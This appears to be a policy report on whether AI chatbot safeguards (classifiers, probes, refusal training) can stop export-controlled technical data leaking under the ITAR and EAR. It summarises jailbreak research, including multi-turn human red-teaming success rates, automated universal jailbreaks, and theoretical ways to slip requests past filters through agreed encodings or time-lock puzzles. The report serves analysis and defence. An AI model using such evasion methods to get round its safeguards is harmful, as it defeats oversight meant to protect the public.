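| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
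|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, mainly because the probe adds almost none and the compute-heavy classifier now rarely runs. The evidence that the final system is more secure is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious jailbreak, the lowest rate of the four systems. But its one success in 198,000 attempts is too close to another system's two in 226,000 to show which is safer. Both look better than the older pair of classifiers.

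Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for the older design in their own table. That improvement is much smaller than the sevenfold one suggested by their comparison with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

### Where to put the cut-off

A classifier gives each message *x* a score *s*(*x*), and the developer chooses a cut-off *c*. The system blocks the message if *s*(*x*) is at least *c*. Raising the cut-off can only add misses and remove false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse.

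The bakery's filter might score three messages like this:

- A customer asks for the ginger cake recipe: 0.9.
- A customer asks whether the cake contains nuts: 0.6.
- The rival baker asks for the recipe in disguise: 0.5.

With a cut-off of 0.7, the filter stops the open request for the recipe but misses the rival's disguised one. With a cut-off of 0.4, it stops both but also blocks the other customer's question about nuts. No cut-off gets all three right, because the harmless question scores higher than the disguised one. To fix that, the bakery has to retrain the classifier so that the disguised question scores higher.

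Where the cut-off belongs depends on how bad each error is. Take a score that is an accurate probability, so that 20% of messages scoring 0.2 really are prohibited, and a miss that is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. Letting a message through then has an expected cost of *ks*, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *s*. Blocking is better when

*s* > 1/(1 + *k*).

With *k* = 100, the cut-off is about 0.01, so it could make sense to block all 1,000 requests for the torpedo manual even though only 20 needed authorisation.

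Developers tend to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and then catch as much as they can within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms, such as 5% of single-message requests in a public collection of chats. Their successors allowed 0.1% on the same collection. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. A catch rate therefore means little without its false-alarm rate, and two companies' catch rates are rarely comparable.

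### The safety margin around Fable 5

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls these requests the "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The classifiers at first blocked almost all biology requests.

A wide margin reduces misses by lowering the cut-off, and it also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a user's wording lowers the score only a little, the request that slips through is likely to come from the harmless band just below the prohibited content. Anthropic classified the bypass reported in June 2026 as one of these minor jailbreaks. A jailbreak that lowers the score a lot would still carry a prohibited request across the whole margin and past the filter.

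The filters raised a great many false alarms. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose harmless requests set off the filters, sometimes in the middle of a task, and recounts a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic had expected users to be frustrated, but argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

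Anthropic released a refined version of its biology classifier in August 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the biology constitution, describing the permitted uses in detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company. They then used it to produce new training data and retrain the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology-related requests redirected to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Users can now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology much more freely.

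The pharmacology student may not notice much difference. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Even a student who only wants to know how a common drug was developed is asking about a toxin and how chemists redesigned it.

It is hard to tell from the 85% figure how much of the gain came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one. Anthropic may have made the classifier better at scoring harmless questions below harmful ones, or it may have raised the cut-off for blocking and accepted more misses. The company says that the new classifier distinguishes better between harmless and dual-use questions, and that it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on the content it is meant to catch. It does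 not give miss rates from before and after the change, which would settle the question. The rewritten constitution makes a real improvement plausible, because the old one blocked nearly the whole subject.

A developer can also reduce false alarms by changing the policy, without improving the classifier. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity filters block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, in part because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities. A developer has less room to do this for export-controlled data because it can't change the Munitions List.

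### When prohibited content is rare

Even an accurate filter will be wrong about most of the messages it blocks if the content it looks for is rare enough. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10 million messages, 100 of which call for controlled information. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would block 95 messages correctly and about 10,000 wrongly.

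The filter therefore correctly blocks 95 messages and misses 5. It also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 messages, or about 10,000. Only 95 of its roughly 10,095 blocks are correct, or 0.94%.

In general, if a share *p* of messages is controlled, and the filter catches a share *r* of these and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the others, the share of blocks that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

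When *p* is tiny, the term with *f* dominates. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only five correct blocks, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 wrong ones.

The table shows three changes to the starting case. In the last two rows, the filter examines only messages on one narrow subject, which make up 100,000 of the 10 million.

| Case | Controlled messages | Caught | Missed | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
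|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Controlled content 100 times as common | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| Narrow filter, with all the controlled messages in its subject | 100 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 49% |
| Narrow filter, with 20 of the controlled messages in its subject | 100 | 19 | 81 | 100 | 16% |

If the controlled content were 100 times as common, about half of the blocks would be correct. A chatbot for a defence contractor's engineers might be closer to this case than a public chatbot. Narrowing the filter has the same effect if all the controlled messages fall within its subject. But export-controlled information is spread over so many industries that the last row is more realistic. In that case the filter misses 81 out of 100 controlled messages, nearly all because it never examines them.

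Assuming that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% is also too optimistic for the narrow cases, because harmless messages on the filter's own subject look more like the prohibited ones than a request for a poem does. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical weapons filter raised false alarms more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. If the narrow filter wrongly blocked 2% of harmless messages on its subject, it would make about 2,000 wrong blocks, and the share of correct blocks in the third row would drop from 49% to under 5%.

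For half of its blocks to be correct in the starting case, the filter could wrongly block only one in about 105,000 harmless messages. Anthropic's 2026 system flagged 1 in 2,000 messages on real traffic. At that rate, a filter would flag 5,000 of the 10 million messages, and at most 100 of those flags could be correct.

One export specialist spending two hours on each of the 10,095 blocked messages would need about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work, to confirm that 95 of the blocks were correct.

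False alarms may still be worth accepting. In the starting case, the filter prevents 95 misses but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so it does more good than harm if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to believe for help with a biological weapon, especially if a false alarm only sends a student to a slightly weaker model. It is much harder to believe for one of the trivial aircraft details that the EAR may control.

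## What filters are trained to catch and what the control lists cover

The content filter that Microsoft supplies with AI models on its cloud service checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It grades text in each category from "safe" to "high", and customers choose the grade at which blocking starts, but the filter never blocks safe text at any setting. Microsoft's guide lists "guns technical specifications" as safe in the violence category, along with hunting and shooting sports. Microsoft presumably meant details such as a hunting rifle's weight and calibre, but a production drawing for a military machine gun also contains technical specifications, and none of the four categories distinguishes between the two.

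Harm filters classify information by what a reader might do with it, while control lists classify it by the item it describes and often, as SIPRI explains, by whether that item meets particular technical specifications. For example, a control list can include a sensor because it works unusually well, a criterion that no harm filter uses.

### What the hazard lists contain

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has one of the most detailed public lists of hazards. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the 12 hazards, which include violent crime, defamation and medical advice without a disclaimer. Two of them cover making weapons. "Indiscriminate weapons" covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives, and "nonviolent crimes" includes the illegal manufacture of firearms. In both, a reply may describe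 the subject but may not enable, encourage or endorse the activity.

Under the benchmark's guidance to human reviewers, a model must not enable dangerous or criminal activity with "uncommon knowledge". This includes classified, non-public or obscure information, as well as available information that the model has assembled into a plan of action. Both ideas are close to ones in export law. But the rule applies only if the knowledge helps someone do something criminal, dangerous or self-harming, so it would not cover instructions for assembling the valve of a greenhouse heater.

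AILuminate's 12 hazards don't include an export category. An unlicensed export is itself a crime, but placing it under "nonviolent crimes" is a stretch, because the offence would lie in giving the reply and not in anything the reply helped the user to do. An export category could follow the pattern of existing categories that judge a reply by what it contains. For example, a reply can break the privacy rule simply by containing someone's home address, and, as with export controls, it matters whether the information is already public.

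The intellectual property category might catch some controlled information by accident. If a model repeats a company's secret process for making turbine blades, the reply may both breach the company's rights and be an unlicensed export. If the model works out an equivalent process by itself, the reply may not breach the company's rights, but it may still be an unlicensed export.

AILuminate has 24,000 test prompts, half for practice and half for official grading, with 1,000 for each hazard in each half. All of them represent malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom ask openly while others use a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None represents an honest engineer asking about a production line, so a model could earn the top grade, "Excellent", and still give controlled production methods to every engineer who asked.

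Llama Guard 4 is Meta's downloadable content filter. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists its 14 categories, including AILuminate's two weapons headings and additions such as false information about elections. The filter reads a conversation and returns "safe" or "unsafe", with codes for any categories the last message violates. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, the categories are based on the MLCommons taxonomy, so their overlap with AILuminate's is weak evidence that the two lists cover everything important.

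Customers can change what these products look for. They can rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions, and Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a preview service for training custom categories. A defence contractor could use either tool to add an export-control category, but it would have to write the definition and check that the filter applied it correctly.

### The 31 headings of the control lists

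The Munitions List has 21 headings and the Commerce Control List has ten. The table matches each one with the nearest category in AILuminate or Llama Guard. The matches are approximate because headings such as "materials" are broad.

| List | Headings | Nearest hazard category |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | Missiles and bombs; explosives; toxicological agents; nuclear weapons | Indiscriminate weapons, at least in part |
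| Munitions | Firearms; ammunition | Weapons crimes, if the manufacture is illegal |
| Munitions | Artillery; warships; ground vehicles; aircraft; submersibles; directed-energy weapons; fire control and imaging | None |
| Munitions | Training equipment; protective equipment; military electronics; materials; spacecraft; gas turbine engines | None |
| Munitions | Classified articles; articles not listed elsewhere | None |
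| Commerce | Nuclear items; special materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins | Indiscriminate weapons, in part |
| Commerce | Telecommunications and information security | Cybercrime, in part |
| Commerce | Materials processing; electronics; computers; sensors and lasers; navigation; marine; aerospace and propulsion | None |

Nine of the 31 headings have at least a partial match, and 22 have none. These counts don't measure how often users ask about each subject. Even the matches are loose; for example, the Commerce heading that includes toxins also includes high-performance materials that are not weapons.

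Adding the missing headings to a filter would be easy but would make a chatbot much less useful. Two of them are "computers" and "electronics", and a chatbot that refused to discuss computers could not help with coding. Users complained loudly when Fable 5's filters blocked most of a single subject, biology. The Just Security article argues that blanket restrictions across everything the ITAR and EAR cover would cripple the models for research, education and business. A useful filter would have to find the controlled portion within each heading, which requires the legal tests for information as well as a list of subjects.

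### Export law in the usage policies

AI companies' usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model, cover conventional weapons better than the hazard lists do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. They don't mention export law, although OpenAI says its rules don't replace legal requirements.

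Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, forbids users to acquire, sell or transfer weapons illegally, or to "circumvent regulatory controls (including licensing or export controls)" to do so. This rule does not specifically address an engineer who receives a controlled paragraph about a sensor, though a general ban on breaking the law might apply. The policy also forbids users to design or produce weapons, or to develop components for operating them, which would cover much of the Munitions List.

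Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention weapons or export law. Its closest provisions forbid content that facilitates violations of law, such as instructions for getting illegal or regulated goods. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using automated systems and human review to look for signs of misuse, including attempts to generate illegal content. Taken literally, that could include an unlicensed export. But "violations of law" is far too broad to train a classifier on, and someone would still have to specify what an export violation looks like.

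The most direct reference to export controls is in Meta's policy for its Llama 3 models, which bars their use for materials or activities subject to the ITAR. A copy of the Llama 4 policy kept by AboutCode, which maintains a database of software licences, has the same clause. Yet Llama Guard 4, the filter Meta designed to work with the Llama 4 models, has no ITAR category.

All these provisions are rules for users, and none of the companies presents export law as something its filters detect. A company can close an account after a violation, but the rule doesn't stop the model from replying. A rule also works only if users know they are breaking it, and an engineer asking about a coating process may not know that the process is on a control list. Meta's rule is harder to enforce because anyone can download a Llama model and run it on their own computer, where Meta can't see the conversation.

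Anthropic says in its policy that its real-time safeguards cover "select domains" and that a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the user has violated the policy. It also offers adjusted safeguards to verified users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its filters therefore block some requests that the policy permits, and they may not check for everything the policy forbids.

Developers don't publish everything their filters look for, so a developer could have an unannounced category for export-controlled data, though the published lists make this unlikely.

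### Harmful information and controlled information

Whether a subject looks harmful is a separate question from whether the law controls it, so there are four combinations. In this table, "controlled" means that some recipients would need a licence. The entries are broad subjects, and whether a particular text is controlled would still depend on its details and its reader.

| | Controlled | Not controlled |
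|---|---|---|
| Looks harmful | Unpublished methods for producing dangerous pathogens and toxins; non-public missile designs | Dangerous information already published; fraud; encouragement of self-harm |
| Looks harmless | Production know-how for certain sensors, materials, engines and AI chips | School physics; recipes; published engineering textbooks |

Harm filters are most useful for export control when controlled information also looks harmful. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the EAR control proprietary information about producing the toxin ricin and the 1918 strain of pandemic influenza. A filter built to prevent biological attacks would be designed to block much of this information, but it would also block it for Americans, who are allowed to receive it under export law.

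Harm filters and export controls can differ on dangerous information that is already published. Under the EAR, published information is generally not controlled. Ghosh and colleagues are also lenient about common knowledge, and say that a model should generally get the same latitude as a search engine. But they want models to avoid especially hazardous material, such as bomb-making recipes, even when it is on the internet. Blocking a published recipe of that kind is therefore correct for a harm filter but a false alarm for an export filter. A developer who tested an export filter mainly on well-known bomb recipes could get an excellent score without learning much about whether the filter detects export-controlled data.

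Controlled information that looks harmless is the hardest for filters to catch. Bloomfield and colleagues list advanced AI chips, specialised radios and fracking equipment among the technologies the EAR cover. Suppose a user in Russia asks how to assemble the greenhouse heater's dorrin valve, and the answer needs a licence. Microsoft's filter would detect no hate, sex, violence or self-harm in the instructions. Llama Guard would detect no crime or weapon and would return "safe". Both results would be correct by their developers' standards.

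Making either filter stricter also wouldn't help. If the ordinary text used to teach a classifier what to allow includes controlled manufacturing know-how, the classifier learns to give that know-how a low score. The valve instructions and a soup recipe might both score 0.01. A lower cut-off would block both or neither, because the score measures harm and is the same for both texts.

Harm filters mostly deal with what one person could do to others soon after reading a reply, while export controls also deal with what a foreign industry could build over several years. Reading about a better way to cast turbine blades hurts nobody, so a filter designed around injuries to people would have no category for it. Some information this innocent probably isn't worth controlling, but the Pentagon's task force thought in 1976 that the United States should protect manufacturing know-how of this kind.

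### The Law Reform Institute's test

In its 2025 Just Security article, the Law Reform Institute reports testing publicly available models from four leading American developers on several categories of the list. The institute worked with an ITAR expert who had previously done commodity jurisdiction analyses for the State Department. They asked straightforward questions and used no jailbreaks or other adversarial methods. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

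The institute presents this as a proof of concept. The article doesn't include the number of questions or refusals, so readers cannot calculate how often a model gives out technical data. The tests date from 2025, and developers have since changed their models and filters.

Nobody built anything to check whether the models' answers were correct. Correctness affects the legal conclusion as well as the practical danger, because only "required" information counts as technical data, and a confidently stated but wrong dimension isn't required to make a part. An experienced assessor would notice a gross error but might miss a slightly wrong tolerance.

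The article also doesn't describe how the assessor established that the information wasn't already public. The institute takes the narrower view of the ITAR's public domain rule, and someone who takes the broader view might count fewer of the replies as technical data. The assessor's background makes the judgement credible, but it is still an opinion on what the State Department would probably decide.

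The institute also kept the tested categories secret, because naming them could help people get around the ITAR. This was sensible, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The published result doesn't show whether safeguards failed on subjects that harm filters are supposed to recognise, such as missiles and toxic agents, or on subjects such as training equipment and gas turbine engines, which a harm filter could miss while working as designed.

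Even with these limits, the test is good evidence that a model with ordinary safeguards may give technical data to someone who simply asks. In the expert's judgement, all four developers' models did so. Only a large error about accuracy or public sources, affecting the replies of all four, would overturn that finding. The test is much weaker evidence about how much controlled information the models hold, or how useful it would be to a foreign weapons programme.

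A follow-up could test whether the safeguards respond to export status. Researchers could ask each model 100 plain questions about controlled weapons subjects, 100 about controlled subjects that look harmless, and 100 about ordinary engineering. If the safeguards blocked 90 of the weapons questions and two in each of the other groups, that would suggest that they respond to weapons content and that export control by itself makes no difference. If they blocked 40 of the harmless-looking controlled questions and still only two of the ordinary ones, they would be responding to something related to export status, even if no developer had announced a filter for it. Having a second expert grade the replies without seeing the first expert's grades would show how much the result depended on one person's reading of the ITAR.

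## Requests worded to mislead a filter

The Law Reform Institute used plain questions, so its test shows how models answer someone who doesn't try to hide the subject, not how well the safeguards work against adversarial prompting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as "adversarial or out-of-distribution prompts" designed to get around safeguards. A prompt is out of distribution if it is unlike the examples a safeguard was trained on.

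### Why the wording matters

Suppose the bakery trains its filter on 10,000 customer messages, 500 of which ask for the ginger cake recipe. The filter learns which word patterns tend to go with those 500. It then correctly classifies 990 of 1,000 new messages from ordinary customers. That 99% accuracy applies to messages like the ones in the training set, but the rival baker can word his request differently. He can keep trying new wordings, and he needs only one that the chatbot can interpret and the filter scores as harmless.

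Wordings that mislead a filter are likely to exist because the chatbot was trained on far more text than the filter. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a form of text that a weaker monitor can't. Across the models in one of the institute's datasets, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concludes that safeguards are strong mainly where developers have worked on them.

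Repeated attempts make a small gap much more useful to an attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past the filter, a person who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures, which improves their odds. Developers also close suspicious accounts, which cuts the number of attempts.

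Developers have responded by adding classifiers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a harmful request then had to get past several systems instead of one. If refusal training and a filter each miss 10% of reworded requests, and they fail independently, only 1% get past both. But if both were trained on similar examples, they may miss the same wordings, and in the worst case 10% still get past both.

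### Deciding what a text means

Two theoretical papers argue that no amount of training could make certain kinds of filter perfect. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with computer programs, which language models can both read and write. It applies Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

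No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the bakery's ginger cake recipe. Suppose one could. Take an unrelated program, A, and write a new program that runs A silently and prints the recipe when A finishes. The new program prints the recipe only if A eventually stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether A stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

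This result is less relevant to a real chatbot because it concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers or to texts of limited length. Also, most technical data isn't a program.

Their other result does cover replies of limited length. It makes four assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule that the user specifies.
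- The user can reverse the rule.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can recover the original.
- The filter sees only the reply and doesn't know the rule.

If a user and a model have agreed on a code, any harmless-looking reply could stand for a forbidden one. The filter can't detect which replies do, so its only consistent options are to block every reply or to block none.

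The assumption about the model's abilities was doubtful in 2023, when Glukhov and colleagues noted that models often made mistakes in arithmetic. It is more realistic for current models, which follow complicated instructions well and can run code. But the assumption about the filter has become less realistic. The strict result doesn't cover filters that examine the request along with the reply, or filters that use the model's activations, and Anthropic's 2026 system does both. The user also has to tell the model which rule to apply, and a filter can check that message. Glukhov and colleagues answer that judging such instructions is undecidable, but this answer relies on the same theorem, which they admit doesn't strictly apply.

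### A filter weaker than its model

A filter normally does much less computation than the model it guards, because otherwise it would add too much to the cost of every reply. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones.

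The proof depends on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to set but slow to solve. The classic puzzle asks for the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. The solver has to square *r* and take the remainder, then do the same to the result, until they have done this *t* times. Cryptographers believe that nobody can skip steps or divide the work among many processors without knowing the primes. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can use them as a shortcut.

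For example, let *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so she calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. She divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60 and gets a remainder of 4. The answer is therefore 2⁴ = 16, which she finds without the ten squarings. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large *t*, the solver may need hours to find an answer that the setter can calculate almost at once.

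In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle and hides it in an ordinary-looking request. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't tell the request from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues also prove three related results. In the table, a *polynomial-time* filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length, the usual mathematical approximation of "practical".

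| What the filter reads | Filters that fail | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Any that run much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| The request | Any polynomial-time filter | One-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist, and the attacker shares a secret key with the model |
| The request | Any polynomial-time filter | Public-key encryption exists, and the model holds the secret half of a published key |
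| The request and the reply | Any polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and nobody can easily see from a reply whether it is harmful |

The models in these proofs are unusual. The one in the first row searches every request for a hidden puzzle, which no developer would want a chatbot to do. Ball and colleagues accept that this is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. Their argument is a reasonable warning against claiming that a filter is unbreakable, but it isn't evidence that the chatbots now in use behave like the model in the proof.

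Some researchers conclude that safety can't come from filters outside a model's internals. Their theorems support the narrower claim that no such filter is guaranteed to work on every possible model. The theorems don't rule out a filter as powerful as the model it filters, or a probe that uses the model's own activations.

### Whether the assumptions hold

Nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions, so a new algorithm could overturn them. One-way functions and public-key encryption fail only if an attacker can break them in polynomial time, so a method that was faster than exponential but slower than polynomial would leave them intact. The classic time-lock puzzle, for example, depends partly on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Mathematicians have had faster-than-exponential factoring methods for decades, and cryptographers choose numbers large enough to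 make those methods impractical.

A faster way to multiply large numbers could speed up each squaring, but the solver would still have to do the squarings in order. A large quantum computer would be a more serious threat to the classic puzzle because it could find the primes. Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles that may withstand quantum computers because they are based on a different problem called Learning With Errors.

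Even if every assumption holds, the theorems are worst-case results. They show that some request can get past a filter of a given kind, but not how many people would find one or how long it would take them. An engineer's plain question about how to assemble the dorrin valve isn't hidden in a time-lock puzzle, so the theorems don't show that a filter would miss it. A filter could stop 999 of every 1,000 controlled replies without contradicting either paper, so only tests can show how well a practical filter works.

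### The 70 percent figure

Just Security's article cites research showing that professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, can bypass safety defences more than 70% of the time. The source is probably *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024), in which Li, Han and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, reported a matching figure.

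Researchers tested four defences on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, a small model even at the time. Experienced red-teamers tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and sometimes a colleague tried again from scratch. Other people and an AI classifier checked the apparent successes. The success rate ranged from 52% to 88%, depending on the defence, and successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

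Testing a defence only against known attacks can be misleading. The developers of a defence called Cygnet had reported that automated attacks never succeeded against it, but human red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. The two tests were set up differently, so their results can't be compared exactly. One reason for the gap is that the automated attacks used a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one.

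Li and colleagues counted the share of harmful requests that the team eventually got answered, perhaps after many messages, so their result doesn't mean that seven out of ten attempts succeed, as the Just Security wording could suggest. They also deliberately left out separate content filters. Their result is good evidence that the refusal methods of 2024 were weak against patient people, but it can't show how often red-teamers would get past a current model with several classifiers around it.

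Subject knowledge may matter too. The red-teamers also spent 240 hours trying to recover biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model, and succeeded less often than on HarmBench. Li and colleagues suspect that the red-teamers needed more expertise in biology. If so, tests by generalists could underestimate how much a turbine engineer could get a model to reveal about turbines.

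Before publishing the conversations, Li and colleagues worked with lawyers to confirm that the collection complied with the ITAR and the EAR, a check that is rare for jailbreak data. They removed many of the conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also deleted every reply the models had written, a precaution that a chatbot's filter can't take.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one for every system it has tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards.

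The safeguards on some systems have become harder to defeat. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert defeated the earlier model's safeguards in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the later model. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

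The institute found that some recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods, while others took specialists many hours. The roughly fortyfold difference therefore doesn't mean the whole industry improved by that much. The institute attributes the variation mostly to how much each company had invested in safeguards and where it chose to use them. The test measured only whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answer.

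In 2026 automation made expert hours a less reliable measure of the effort an attack takes, because software can do the searching for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute announced in February that it had an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described the institute's staff using software to overcome a system's refusal. The system, which the reporters agreed not to name, eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

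Developers also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That figure doesn't show how secure the model is. Developers' test scores are also hard to compare over time because the tests change. Before it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its older jailbreak test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts during the conversation. A drop in the score at that point might only reflect the harder test.

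The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that administers the EAR. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company strengthened them in June 2026, and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is relaying a favourable government opinion of its own product, and its account includes no hours or success rates to compare with the British results. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, though it expected people to find narrower ones.

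Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These are sensible measures of a cyberattack's danger, but they are poorly suited to export law. A jailbreak that reveals one unpublished procedure for a torpedo valve might score low because it works on nothing else, or because weaker models give the same answer, even though the procedure would still need a licence.

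### Subjects outside the tests

The strongest results come from biological misuse and, for Fable 5, from cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the control lists. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other malicious requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other requests. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, so his figures show the size of the gap but don't independently confirm it.

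The ten-minute figure applies to content that the developer was trying to block. If a model has no safeguard for production know-how about gas turbine engines, a user can ask for it directly, without spending time on a workaround. Even in areas that developers do guard, the institute saw models answer some malicious requests directly.

A new filter for turbine know-how might not become as robust as the ones for biology. The institute suggests that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more without annoying people. Machining, sensors and electronics have an enormous number of harmless uses, so a developer might have to accept many more false alarms to get the same seven hours of protection.

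Testers could measure this by working through the control lists one heading at a time. They would ask plain questions first, and time how long an expert takes to get an answer only if the model refused. An expert might need seven hours to get an answer about toxicological agents, while the model might answer a plain question about turbine engines immediately. The testers would need to report both results, because an average of three and a half hours would not describe either subject.

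## Controlled content inside coding, engineering and fiction tasks

Unlike the red-teamers in those tests, many people who get controlled information from a chatbot won't have set out to find it. They will be debugging a program, adjusting a design or writing a novel, and the task will happen to need something controlled. Their requests aren't disguised, so training a filter to recognise disguises doesn't help.

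### Why an innocent purpose doesn't settle the matter

A harm filter estimates, in effect, how likely a reply is to help someone do damage, and the surrounding task is good evidence of that. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who bluntly ask how to assemble the torpedo's dorrin valve want to build a torpedo, but only one of every 1,000 who need the same instructions to fix a bug in a stock-control program does. A filter that blocks at a probability of 1% stops the first group and lets the second through, which is reasonable as a judgement of harm. The coding task makes the request look a hundred times less dangerous, but it doesn't change the request's export status. If all 2,000 people are Brazilians in Brazil, every one of them needs State Department authorisation.

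Export status depends mostly on what the information is required for. A reader's good purpose seldom removes a control, although the catch-all rules can add one if the purpose is bad.

Even in cybersecurity, where developers have worked hardest on this problem, filters depend heavily on context. Anthropic sorts cyber work into four groups for Fable 5's classifiers: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Debugging is benign but debugging malware is prohibited, so the classifier has to recognise the program as well as the activity. In the high-risk group, which includes penetration testing, Anthropic considers work legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It aims to block that whole group until it has better ways to restrict access to trusted users. Export-controlled data would be harder to filter, because a classifier can often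 recognise malware by what it does, while a drawing of a valve may not show that the valve is for a torpedo.

### Code

Some code is itself controlled. The ITAR's definition of technical data includes software directly related to a defence article, whether it is source code, which programmers read and write, or object code, which computers run. By contrast, the EAR's deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, according to Harvard Law Review.

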